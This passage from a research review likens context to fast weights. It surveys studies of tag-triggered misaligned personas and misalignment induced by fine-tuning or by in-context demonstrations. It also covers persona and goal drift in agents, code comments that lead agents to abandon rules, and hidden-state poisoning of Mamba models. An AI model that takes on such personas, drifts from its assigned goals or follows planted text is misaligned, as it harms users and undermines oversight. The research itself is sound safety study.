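and an untagged question returns $-1.28n$. If the keys ignored the tag, the two sets of examples would cancel, and both questions would return zero.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 tagged Hitler facts mixed with ordinary data, so that the persona appeared only with the tag. Contrary examples with the tag lowered the persona's rate on tagged questions from 60 percent to zero, but with untagged examples the rate rose to 72 percent. Someone who tried to correct this model through ordinary, untagged conversation would therefore see no improvement on tagged questions.

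Berczi and colleagues conclude that the model holds separate beliefs about who is speaking with the tag and without it. But if those beliefs were fully separate, the rate would have stayed at 60 percent instead of rising by 12 points. In the memory example, each untagged AI answer adds $0.28$ to the result for a tagged question, which would produce a rise. With the keys $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, it would subtract $0.28$, so the memory account is consistent with the rise but doesn't predict it. The rise may also be chance. If each rate is based on 100 answers, as in the researchers' main experiment, sampling alone could produce a difference that large.

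Fine-tuning without deliberate tags can have a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate was 25 percent when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as a Python string. The ordinary data had confined the misalignment to contexts that resembled the code, so testing only in the usual format would have missed nearly all of it.

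A cue can bring out the persona even when its meaning differs from that of the training prompt. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the tagged Hitler facts under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked its name in the tagged format, the model nearly always claimed to be Hitler with that system prompt and almost never without it. The opposite instruction, never to adopt any unexpected characters, also brought out the persona at substantial rates, though the rates for such prompts varied widely between training runs. This could easily happen in a memory that matches keys by resemblance, because the two instructions share most of their words.

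Zhao and colleagues studied what determines whether a trained behaviour stays tied to the context it was trained in. They fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, each under one of 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from those of its default persona. The further a prompt moved them, the more the trained behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Behaviours trained under a prompt close to the default, such as one calling the model a helpful assistant, tended to spread to other contexts. The persona active during training therefore affects how widely the effects of a change to the slow weights appear.

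### What a shared scale explains

Putting training and context on one log-odds scale explains the S-shaped rise and why a more heavily trained persona takes more evidence to reverse. But it doesn't show that the two kinds of change are the same inside the model, because any two influences on a probability can be written as shifts in log odds, just as any effect of a prompt can be written as a weight patch.

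A single number also can't describe where a persona will appear. The tagged model needed at least two, one for each kind of question. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that in fine-tuned models, the rate at which a persona appeared inside the training domain often predicted its rate outside, along a straight line on the probit scale. That scale stretches rates near 0 and 100 percent, much as log odds do. But the slope of the line depended on which layers fine-tuning updated, and for an unsafe persona it was steeper when the researchers updated only early layers. Two models could therefore show a persona equally often in the training domain but at different rates outside it.

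Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared how harmful behavior spreads to new questions after training and after in-context examples. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and found that the models' answers were less harmful when the activations for a question were further from those for the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged $-0.75$. When they instead gave the original models eight examples of evil answers in context, the correlation averaged $+0.43$ and ranged from about zero to $+0.77$. This difference may not mean that context and training work differently, because the in-context examples answered general questions and contained no insecure code, and the researchers appear to have measured distance from the code in both cases. A fair test would use the same examples for training and prompting, and measure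 distance from those examples.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether taking on a persona changes what a model represents as true. They trained a probe, a simple read-out from the activations, to separate true statements from false ones, then applied it to false claims that each historical figure would have believed. One such claim, accepted by Darwin's contemporaries, was that an ether carries light. Prompts, biographical facts in the context and fine-tuning on in-character answers all changed what Llama said, but had little effect on how it represented these claims. On a scale from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones, fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the claims' scores by only 0.05. Fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The probe may be measuring plausibility instead of belief,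 but the models' behaviour also differed. When challenged, the emergently misaligned model defended its false claims 56 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the model fine-tuned on a historical persona.

Some changes to the slow weights were almost as shallow as a prompt, so the distinction between fast and slow weights doesn't fully explain the difference in depth. Training on a character the model already knows may mostly teach it to select that character, as the context also does.

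A reader who tried to repeat the experiment of Berczi and colleagues found more direct signs of role-play. Given 15 facts in a single user message, Llama wrote that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile, and it answered the question about gender roles by describing that person's likely views. A team member replied that they had seen the same thing, and that persona change through context is "largely role-play", whereas early experiments suggested that fine-tuned personas go deeper. Harmful advice is still harmful when given in a role, but the distinction matters for how long the effect lasts, because a model playing a role may drop it more readily when the context changes.

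### Text to continue and text to consult

Afonin and colleagues (2026) showed that harmful examples in the context can also cause emergent misalignment. They gave models narrow examples of bad behaviour and then asked unrelated questions. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling models to prioritise the context made it stronger. Liu and colleagues point out that "following the context" could mean different things. A list of an assistant's answers suggests a way of behaving, while a document contains claims to assess.

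To separate these, they took sets of eight pieces of reckless advice, about either finance or extreme sports, and presented the same text in two ways. As demonstrations, each piece was an assistant's answer to a user's question, and the prompt ended with a space for the next answer. As documents, the pieces were excerpts to consult. The researchers then put 64 other questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, using ten sets of advice for each subject. With financial advice, 30.6 percent of answers were misaligned when the advice appeared as demonstrations and 0.6 percent when it appeared as documents. With sports advice, the figures were 32.3 and 0.8 percent. The gap was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. In one misaligned answer to these questions, Gemini told someone lonely after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family at home.

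The demonstrations differed from the documents in several ways at once, so the researchers varied the presentation of one set of financial advice.

| Presentation of the same harmful advice | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
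| The same log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3 |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0 |

The question-and-answer format had almost no effect when the answers were labeled as examples not to follow. Documents had the largest effect of all when the prompt included an instruction to imitate them. Harmful content was still necessary. When the researchers replaced the harmful advice with safe text of the same length, the model gave no misaligned answers, even when instructed to continue in the same way.

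The instruction seems to change how much the examples count. A formula that adds up only the content of the examples can't produce this table, because the advice was the same in every row. Adding a separate term for the instruction could fit the percentages, since rates near zero can look similar even when their log odds differ greatly. But this would make less sense, because an instruction to carry on as before would then push the model towards harm even after safe examples.

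In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers in earlier turns of a conversation, as the assistant's own replies, and sometimes ended the prompt with an instruction to continue the preceding pattern. With the financial advice, adding this instruction raised Gemini's rate of misaligned answers from 4.8 to 52.4 percent. Like the refusal in SafeEnd, the instruction comes after the text it acts on, so the stored advice was the same with or without it, and the difference came from how later tokens used that advice. A measure of what the examples write to memory would therefore detect none of this effect.

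The source of the text also mattered for some models only. When the same advice came from a software tool instead of the assistant, the instruction to continue still raised Gemini's rate to 44.8 percent. Grok 4.1 reached 35.2 percent with the assistant's replies but only 1 percent with the tool's output. In a smaller test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no misalignment from demonstrations.

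Adding more examples didn't strengthen the effect either. With financial demonstrations, Gemini's rate was about 40 percent for two to eight examples, then fell to 9 percent with 32 and 8 percent with 64, as refusals became more common. This test used only one set of examples, so their particular content or the length of the prompt may explain the fall. Even so, if the writes were additive, we would expect the rate to rise. A long run of reckless advice may be easier to recognise as something to refuse.

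A system message could remove the effect. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini the same user messages, which told it to continue the harmful pattern, with and without a system message that called the text untrusted evidence. Without the system message, 40 to 56 percent of answers were misaligned, depending on the attack and the subject. With it, none of the 105 answers in each condition was misaligned. Unlike the instruction at the end, a system message comes before the examples, so it can change both what the model stores about them and how it uses them later.

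Keys and values above the first layer also reflect earlier text, so the same sentence could leave a different trace when it is presented as advice to imitate than when it is presented as a quotation. But the fast-weight update rule only determines how traces combine. To predict whether a document or transcript will change a model's persona, we also need to know whether the model will treat that text as behaviour to continue, which depends on what it learned about conversations in training.

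## Why do personas and goals drift in long sessions?

In most long sessions, such as when a programmer and a coding agent work through a few hundred requests, the only new text is the work itself. If context acts as a temporary change of weights, this text should also change the model's behaviour, even though nobody added it as an example.

The fast-weight account predicts that drift in such sessions should grow as relevant text accumulates, although in the toy example, whether the growth ever stops depends on the update rule. Drift should also depend on how closely the text resembles the situation in which the behaviour comes up. Unrelated text can weaken an instruction only by making it fade or by drawing some attention away from it. Finally, text that favours the original behaviour should reverse the drift.

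Some of the evidence concerns persona drift, in which the way a model presents itself shifts away from its trained or assigned character over a conversation. The rest concerns goal drift in agents, and a model could show either kind of drift without the other.

### Does an instruction lose its share of attention?

The oldest explanation of drift needs nothing except length. If a model spread its attention evenly over its context, an instruction of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ later tokens would get a share of

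$$\frac{P}{P+t}.$$

A 100-token instruction would have 10 percent of the attention after 900 more tokens and 1 percent after 9,900.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts. One might have to reply in French, while the other had to be full of joy. At each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a program to score how well the answer followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, the copy they tested gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's, which it had never seen.

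A falling share of attention could explain why the first instruction weakened, but not how the tested copy picked up its partner's instruction. The copy could have learned that instruction only from the partner's messages, which suggests that those messages worked as examples.

In one attention head of LLaMA2-7B, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn, which isn't the pattern simple dilution predicts. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's own words stay close to what is already in its context, while the partner's words take the conversation in new directions. They also point out that they only showed attention decay and drift occurring together, and they measured the two in models of different sizes.

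They then tried to counter the drift by raising the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k=0.5$, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. For the same loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test, the model followed its instructions on average at least as well as it did with two other methods, although repeating the system prompt worked better late in the conversation. Extra attention helped, but it might have done so even if the instructions had weakened for a reason other than lost attention.

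A more direct measure is how much of a prompt remains in a model's activations. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave small models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, so any remaining difference in activations had to come from the prompts. After $t$ tokens, the difference had shrunk roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$. In all but the first layers, $\alpha$ was between about 0.55 and 0.7, whereas pure dilution would give $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0.6$, the difference falls to about a quarter when the text becomes ten times as long. It faded at the same rate whether the prompts were unrelated sentences or sentences that differed in one word. When Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens to cancel the dilution, the decay stopped or reversed.

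A prompt's direct trace therefore fades, at least in models with up to 1.5 billion weights. But the text Xiang placed after the prompt was unrelated encyclopedia prose. In a real session, the model writes much of the text itself, and a model that has answered in French for an hour has a context full of French. Those replies can keep it following an instruction after the direct trace has faded. This may be why increasing attention to the instruction helped only modestly when Xiang tested it in multi-turn conversations.

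### A change of manner in coding sessions

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 long sessions that volunteers donated from real work with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. At chosen points, the researchers copied the conversation so far, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0, for an unhedged personal claim, to 3, for a typical assistant's reply that disclaims personal preferences.

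As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length and turn pattern. The drift score is the filler score minus the score after the real session, so it leaves out any effect that length alone has on both scores.

The researchers tested 23 models from ten organisations on one session of 9,643 agent steps. Seventeen of them scored at least 0.30 lower after the session than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0.83, while Cohere's Command R7B rose by 0.15. Claude Opus 4.1's score hardly changed, but this doesn't mean its persona was stable, because it scored only 0.88 after filler and had little room to fall. Since Claude had produced the session, most of the models were picking up another model's manner, and the test doesn't show how they would drift in their own sessions.

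Drift began early. The table gives the drift score for four Claude models after different numbers of steps.

| Agent steps | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

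Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so the small rises and falls after step 25 mean little. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 showed drift at the first checkpoint, and slightly less of it in the last third of a session than in the first third. The models usually read a fixed length of about 30,000 characters, so later checkpoints didn't give them more text. But the researchers found the same flat pattern when they repeated the test with complete sessions.

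The history of the particular session hardly mattered. Replacing it with an unrelated real session, or shuffling it, changed Sonnet 5's average score by less than 0.02. After real sessions, Sonnet 5 scored 0.20 lower than after filler and 0.68 lower than with no earlier context, so filler may also lower the score. Much of the change that a user would notice, compared with a new chat, therefore seems to come with any long context.

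The measured drift also depends on the judge. For Sonnet 5 across the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drift of 0.17, but five judges together put it at 0.04, about 1 percent of the scale. The judges did agree on which models drifted more. On the session with 23 models, a second judge scored answers from 19 of them and found the same average drift as the first, 0.32. Ding and colleagues also found an effect without using a judge. They asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, and four Claude models broke this rule 18 to 53 percentage points more often after real sessions than after filler.

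In September 2026, the researchers added three newer models. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20, the largest drift in the study, while Claude Fable 5.1 drifted by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01. Newer models therefore do not reliably drift less than older ones.

These changes are all in how the models talk. When asked who they were, the models still identified themselves as AI systems. A model that names Python as its favourite language may also be working on the user's task as faithfully as before. When three models had to continue an interrupted coding task, their next tool call was more accurate if they were given the real session rather than an unrelated one, apparently because the real session contained the relevant files and errors. But when the researchers scored failed calls as zero, the gain was clear for only one model.

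The shift in manner may not be a move away from the assistant persona as *The Assistant Axis* defines it. Ding and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B's activations back towards the assistant end of that axis. The activations moved as intended, but the answers became slightly less assistant-like.

### Goals in a simulated fund

Work on goal drift starts from *Technical Report*, in which Arike and colleagues had agents manage a simulated investment fund. Some stocks served a profit goal and others a low-emissions goal, so each purchase showed which goal the agent was following. The agents received news stories and emails containing arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch to it. When the system prompt merely stated that the goal was profit, this pressure produced drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Drift was much lower when the prompt included instructions to pursue only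 profit and ignore emissions.

In a second test, the system prompt told the agent to seek profit first, as a means of cutting emissions later, and then to return to the emissions goal. The longer the profit phase, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost completely to its goal after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

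A longer profit phase puts more text between the instruction and the decision, but it also contains more examples of seeking profit. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Nearly all the drift scores were much lower, so distance alone explained little of the drift. They then kept the original user messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of random replies. An agent that imitates nonsense can't use its trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without preferring profit. The models that drifted most in this test also tended to drift most in the original one, but few of these correlations were statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence for imitation suggestive.

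Menon and colleagues tested the idea on newer models that had resisted direct pressure. They had each model continue, for ten more steps, a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. Every model continued the same run, so the experiment can't show how much the details of the history matter.

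Longer inherited histories led to more drift. In these histories, GPT-4o-mini had pursued a temporary goal and then failed to switch back properly. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning returned to zero drift when the temporary phase had lasted 16 steps, but only GPT-5.1 did when it had lasted 32. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt covered the whole budget. However, the agents had inherited a portfolio as well as a context, and clearing the context would not have sold the old stocks.

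The researchers also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of others despite pressure to rank them by medical need. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably. Menon and colleagues suspect the simpler task made recovery easier. Re-sorting the queue also replaces the previous order completely, whereas a trader has to notice and undo earlier purchases.

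### The agent's own record

An agent's good conduct also serves as a set of examples for its later steps. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents under direct pressure can keep to their goal by repeating what they did at the start. If so, this tendency to repeat earlier steps would make an agent look stable when its early steps were right and unstable when it inherits wrong ones.

Menon and colleagues tested this by reversing the instruction. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then ran for ten more after the researchers rewrote the original system prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning turned on, Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. Messages in the second phase also argued for profit, so the models' record of pursuing profit wasn't the only influence. But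 these same models had resisted 30 steps of such messages when their record matched the instruction.

Obeying the system prompt over a direct user order is a poor guide to whether a model will keep to it after a long history. In a separate test of this instruction hierarchy, the system prompt asked for profit and the first user message asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had drifted badly in other tests. The Gemini models and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning nearly always followed the user, although they had resisted drift better than Qwen in several tests. A low score isn't necessarily a fault, since it can be reasonable to follow a user who openly changes the goal.

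The direction of drift also depends on training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another, with comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule put speed ahead of security checks, GPT-5 mini broke it in none of its runs at first, but in all of them by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini hardly drifted. When privacy conflicted with usefulness, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 drifted towards privacy, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from it.

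A constant from the slow weights, like the $b$ in the toy example, would produce this kind of asymmetry. But the comments on the two sides were worded differently, so one set may have been more persuasive. When an agent abandons a rule to protect passwords, many users would welcome the drift, but anyone who can add comments to the code could exploit the same tendency by inventing a security concern.

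The newest models in these goal studies are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, and Anthropic has released Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The September tests in *ContextEcho* included three of these four newer models but measured manner rather than goals.

### Do reminders and summaries reverse drift?

Ding and colleagues tried to restore the assistant's manner with an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and showed it how to give a one-line command. To test whether the content mattered, they compared this exchange with others of the same shape on unrelated topics. The table gives Sonnet 5's average score on the 0 to 3 scale over ten sessions.

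| Text added to the session | Score |
|---|---|
| Reminder before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |
| One reminder exchange | 2.91 |
| Unrelated exchange: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Unrelated exchange: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Unrelated exchange: note headings | 1.90 |
| Nothing | 1.54 |

The unrelated exchanges recovered 0.36 to 0.62 points, so any short, orderly exchange partly resets the manner. The rest of the gain came from the reminder's content, which gave almost exactly the answer that would score well. If the context has just stated that the model has no aesthetic preferences, the model will probably deny having a favourite language, whether or not its persona has been restored. On strict formats that the reminder didn't mention, it worked no better than the unit conversions.

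Manner still scored near the top of the scale 100 messages after the reminder, but when the session's original goal was repeated instead, the effect on manner faded. That goal was about the coding work, so the fading is not evidence that reminders fail to restore goals.

Reminders had a much shorter effect in Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. Other models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, although the friend never asked the student to change. Repeating the full persona description slowed the decline by 35 to 38 percent, and a two-sentence reminder by 22 to 27 percent.

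Leins and colleagues showed each reminder to the model for a single reply and then removed it. Ratings held roughly steady in the stretches after a reminder and fell by about 5 points in the others, although those included the steep decline at the start. *ContextEcho* left its reminder in the context, which may explain why its effect lasted so much longer. The student's improved replies did stay in the context, but they weren't enough to stop the next decline.

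Giving reminders only after the persona had measurably drifted worked no better overall than giving them on a fixed schedule. No method stopped the decline completely, but the most effective one slowed it by 87 percent. It used a separate model to identify which symptoms had faded and write an instruction about them. The researchers drew those symptoms from the same questionnaire they used for scoring, so some of the gain may come from instructing the model on the items being scored.

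Long coding sessions also go through compaction, in which the system replaces the history with a shorter summary. If drift comes from the accumulated text, removing most of that text might reduce it. Ding and colleagues compared drift before and after 169 compactions and found an average change of $-0.03$, too small to matter by the standard they had set in advance. Drift may still depend on the text, because a few steps of work were enough to produce it in some models, so the summary and the first new messages could have brought it back. The test also measured only the models' answers, not how easily new text could overturn them. In the coin-toss experiments, summaries did change how easily answers could be overturned.

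### Scoring the predictions

Goals drifted more when the session contained a longer history of the wrong behaviour, but the change of manner levelled off within a few dozen steps. In a purely additive memory, that change should have kept growing. A delta-rule memory would level off, and so would a softmax layer once the session's text had taken nearly all the attention. The belief account can also explain the plateau, since a few exchanges may be enough to identify the kind of conversation. The fading of the student persona is harder to explain, because every early reply in character was an example that an additive memory should have used to strengthen the persona. This points to dilution or to the pull of the trained assistant.

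The prediction that **drift depends on similarity** has barely been tested, because none of these studies measured similarity. Two findings fit it. Real work changed the models' manner more than filler did, and nonsense in the agent's own replies had a larger effect than the same length of nonsense in a user's message. But unrelated coding sessions caused as much drift as the original, even though coding sessions contain little talk of favourite languages. Any relevant resemblance must therefore lie in something general, such as tone or format, which is easy to find after the fact. To test the prediction, researchers would have to measure the overlap between keys first and use it to forecast which sessions cause drift.

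**Contrary text reverses drift.** Reminders reversed or at least slowed drift in both studies that tried them. However, the belief account also predicts this, and we would expect it anyway because models follow instructions. The size of the effect is better evidence about the mechanism. In *ContextEcho*, 78 tokens outweighed about 30,000 characters of text. An additive memory could do this only if the reminder's writes were far stronger than the rest. A delta-rule memory could do it with one late write under the right key, and softmax could do it with one very close match.

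When GPT-5.1 took over a drifted run, it went back to following the system prompt without a reminder, even though the pressure continued. The prompt had been in the context throughout, and the other models had the same text, so the difference must lie in the models themselves. It most likely comes from how training affected the weight they give an instruction relative to a record of ignoring it, which the update rule alone doesn't determine.

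## Where does the comparison with synaptic plasticity break down?

GPT-5.1 could return to its system prompt after a long run of drift because the whole prompt was still in its context. When experience changes the strength of a synapse, the connection between two neurons, the new strength replaces the old one and no copy of the old one remains. Attention most resembles synaptic plasticity in how a single change comes about, but what happens to the change afterwards differs much more and matters more for goal stability.

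### What happens at a synapse

One neuron signals another by releasing a chemical, often glutamate, at a synapse. Receptors on the receiving neuron then let in charged particles, which makes that neuron more likely to fire. A synapse is stronger if it has more of these receptors or if they conduct better. Activity changes this strength on several timescales, which is called synaptic plasticity.

The fastest forms of synaptic plasticity, facilitation and depression, strengthen or weaken a synapse that has just been active and usually fade within seconds. Hebbian changes need activity on both sides of the synapse. NMDA receptors detect this because they open only when glutamate reaches a neuron that is already active. They let in calcium, which activates enzymes that modify AMPA receptors, which carry most of the fast signal. The synapse can begin to strengthen within seconds, as Irie and Gershman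 note in the biological half of their primer. The change tends to decay unless calcium also triggers the production of new proteins. If it does, the neuron adds AMPA receptors to the synapse and the change can last, a step called consolidation.

How much a synapse changes depends both on whether the neurons it connects fire together and on neuromodulators such as dopamine, which affect how readily it changes. The same firing may therefore cause a lasting change when a reward follows and little change otherwise.

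### Counterparts of the update rules

Irie and Gershman start from a simple case in which the key and the query are the same vector. The synapse from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ changes by

$$\Delta W_{ji}\propto v_j k_i,$$

where $k_i$ is the firing rate of the sending neuron and $v_j$ is the calcium that has built up in the receiving one. This is the write of linear attention, one entry at a time. They propose that the fast-weight matrix corresponds to AMPA receptors and that the matrix producing the values corresponds to NMDA receptors. The timing fits, because AMPA plasticity can take seconds while NMDA plasticity is usually slower, and experimenters can induce either one without the other. The table lists their suggestions for the other rules.

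| Fast-weight rule | Proposed biological counterpart |
|---|---|
| Additive write (linear attention) | AMPA receptors change when input coincides with calcium |
| Delta rule | Recent activity sets a calcium threshold, and the synapse weakens below it |
| Constant decay (RetNet) | Molecules at the synapse turn over and diffuse away |
| Decay that depends on the input (Mamba2) | Activity affects how long a change lasts, partly through protein synthesis |

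Each of these biological processes has experimental support, but the evidence that they combine into a fast-weight memory is much weaker. Irie and Gershman call their proposal "highly speculative and preliminary". The delta rule requires the strongest biological assumption, that a threshold follows the neuron's own firing closely enough to represent the stored value. Evidence that a threshold exists does not establish this. The proposal also leaves out the randomness of real synapses and the limited time window in which two events can count as coincident.

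Attention may resemble behavioural timescale plasticity more closely than it resembles Hebb's rule. In Hebb's rule, the second factor is the receiving neuron's own activity, whereas attention computes the value separately from the layer's output. Behavioural timescale plasticity, which occurs in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, also does not depend on the receiving neuron's firing. Irie and Gershman describe it as a fast-weight system in which one region supplies the keys and queries and another supplies a signal that gates the change.

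### Transformers with plasticity built in

Another way to examine the comparison is to give a transformer plastic connections and see whether they help. Chaudhary (2025), in *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, added fast weights to the feed-forward layers of small transformers. Each layer's effective weights were its trained weights plus a fast part, $w$, which started at zero in every sequence. The Hebbian version updated the fast part by

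$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t)\,w_t+\eta_t\,\alpha\circ(u_t z_t^{\top}),$$

where $u_t$ is the layer's input, $z_t$ is its output and $\alpha$ holds a learned rate for each connection. The network computes the gate $\eta_t$ at every step, in imitation of a neuromodulator. A second version replaced the product $u_t z_t^{\top}$ with the gradient of a loss that the network generated for itself.

The table gives averages over three training runs. In the recall task, the network had to repeat five symbols after a delay of 20 steps. In the image tasks, it saw one labelled example of each of five classes.

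| Task | No plasticity | Hebbian | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed recall (% correct) | 72.1 | 72.7 | 74.5 |
| Cue and reward pairs (loss) | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.064 |
| Regression from ten examples (squared error) | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| Photographs (% correct) | 28.9 | 31.9 | 27.4 |
| Handwritten characters (% correct) | 19.2 | 23.7 | 20.1 |

Chaudhary concludes that the gradient rule suits tasks with constant feedback and long delays, that Hebbian plasticity suits tasks with a few labelled examples, and that neither is needed when there is little to remember. But most of the differences in performance are small. Guessing would score 20 percent on the image tasks, so even the best result on characters is barely above chance. In the recall task, the plain transformer's average was lower than the gradient version's, but only by about as much as the plain transformer's own results varied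 between runs.

The gradient version's lead in recall may not come from its fast weights, which stayed close to zero. Its gate, which also sets how fast old traces fade, averaged 0.084. At a constant 0.084, only 17 percent of a trace would survive the 20-step delay, whereas the Hebbian version's average of 0.0004 would preserve 99 percent. Attention had direct access to the earlier symbols, so it may account for most of the recall in every version. A transformer already has a fast memory, so a second one may add little. This would fit the results for older recurrent networks, which have no attention. Hebbian plasticity raised their accuracy on the photographs from 39.9 to 55.5 percent, a much larger gain than the transformer's three points.

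Chaudhary also set the Hebbian gate to zero, which lowered accuracy on the photographs to 29.6 percent, and concluded that the method depends on adaptive gating. But a gate of zero stops all writing to the fast weights, so the test shows at most that the fast weights helped. Showing that the gate opened at the right moments would require a comparison with a constant gate.

*On-Chip Learning via Transformer In-Context Learning* (Finkbeiner and Neftci, 2024) runs ordinary softmax attention on a plasticity circuit. It uses Intel's Loihi 2 chip, which imitates neurons that communicate by brief spikes and has artificial synapses that can change using only signals that reach them locally. One set of synapses stores the keys and another stores the values, with a separate neuron for each token in between. Writing a key takes two signals, the key itself and a spike from the new token's neuron. Writing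 a value takes a spike from the same neuron and the value itself, which reaches the synapse as an external factor.

A four-layer model with two layers running on the chip classified handwritten characters that were not in its training data. Given one example of each of five characters, it got 86.1 percent right, compared with 93.1 percent for the same model in ordinary arithmetic. With twenty characters, the scores were 60.9 and 77.7 percent. The chip's scores are approximate because they come from at most 256 tasks.

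A circuit designed for plasticity can therefore carry out softmax attention. But the spike that triggers a write only marks the next place in memory, whereas in Hebb's rule it would reflect the neuron's response to its input. The chip uses plasticity to store a list of tokens, each in its own synapses, and reuses synapses only when the memory window is full, starting with the oldest.

### What new text does to old

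In the brain, many memories share the same synapses, so learning one thing can alter the memory of another. A fixed-size fast-weight matrix has the same weakness, but softmax attention doesn't, because it never edits its stored entries. A softmax model that has drifted from an instruction still has the whole instruction available, whereas a recurrent model that has overwritten it would need to read it again.

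Storing entries separately imposes a hard limit on length. Practical systems set a maximum and discard whatever falls outside it, so an instruction past the limit disappears all at once unless the system keeps it in place or repeats it.

Some hybrids combine a limited attention window with a recurrent matrix that later text can overwrite. In the hybrid that Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested, attention covers only about the last 2,000 tokens, so an older instruction can act only through the recurrent matrix or through its earlier effects on other tokens.

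Attackers can also cause overwriting deliberately. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) describes inputs that make a recurrent model overwrite its state, so that it fails to retrieve earlier text. Attention layers only partly protect hybrid models, and optimised versions of the attack could make Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion weights, collapse. In a pure softmax model, an attacker would have to draw attention away from the earlier entries, because the input cannot erase them.

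A changed synapse also stays changed for later signals, whereas the weight change equivalent to a prompt differs from token to token. Testing a prompted model on a few requests is therefore a poor guide to how the prompt affects its responses to other requests.

### Clearing, waiting and deleting

Clearing the context removes its fast weights completely, and the next conversation starts from the trained dispositions. People can't clear their own memories this way, but short-term changes at their synapses decay with time. A model's fast weights change only when it processes tokens, even in designs with built-in decay. If a user leaves a conversation for a month and the system restores it unchanged, the model resumes with exactly the same fast weights. Waiting therefore doesn't reverse any drift, and an operator who wants it gone has to add or remove text.

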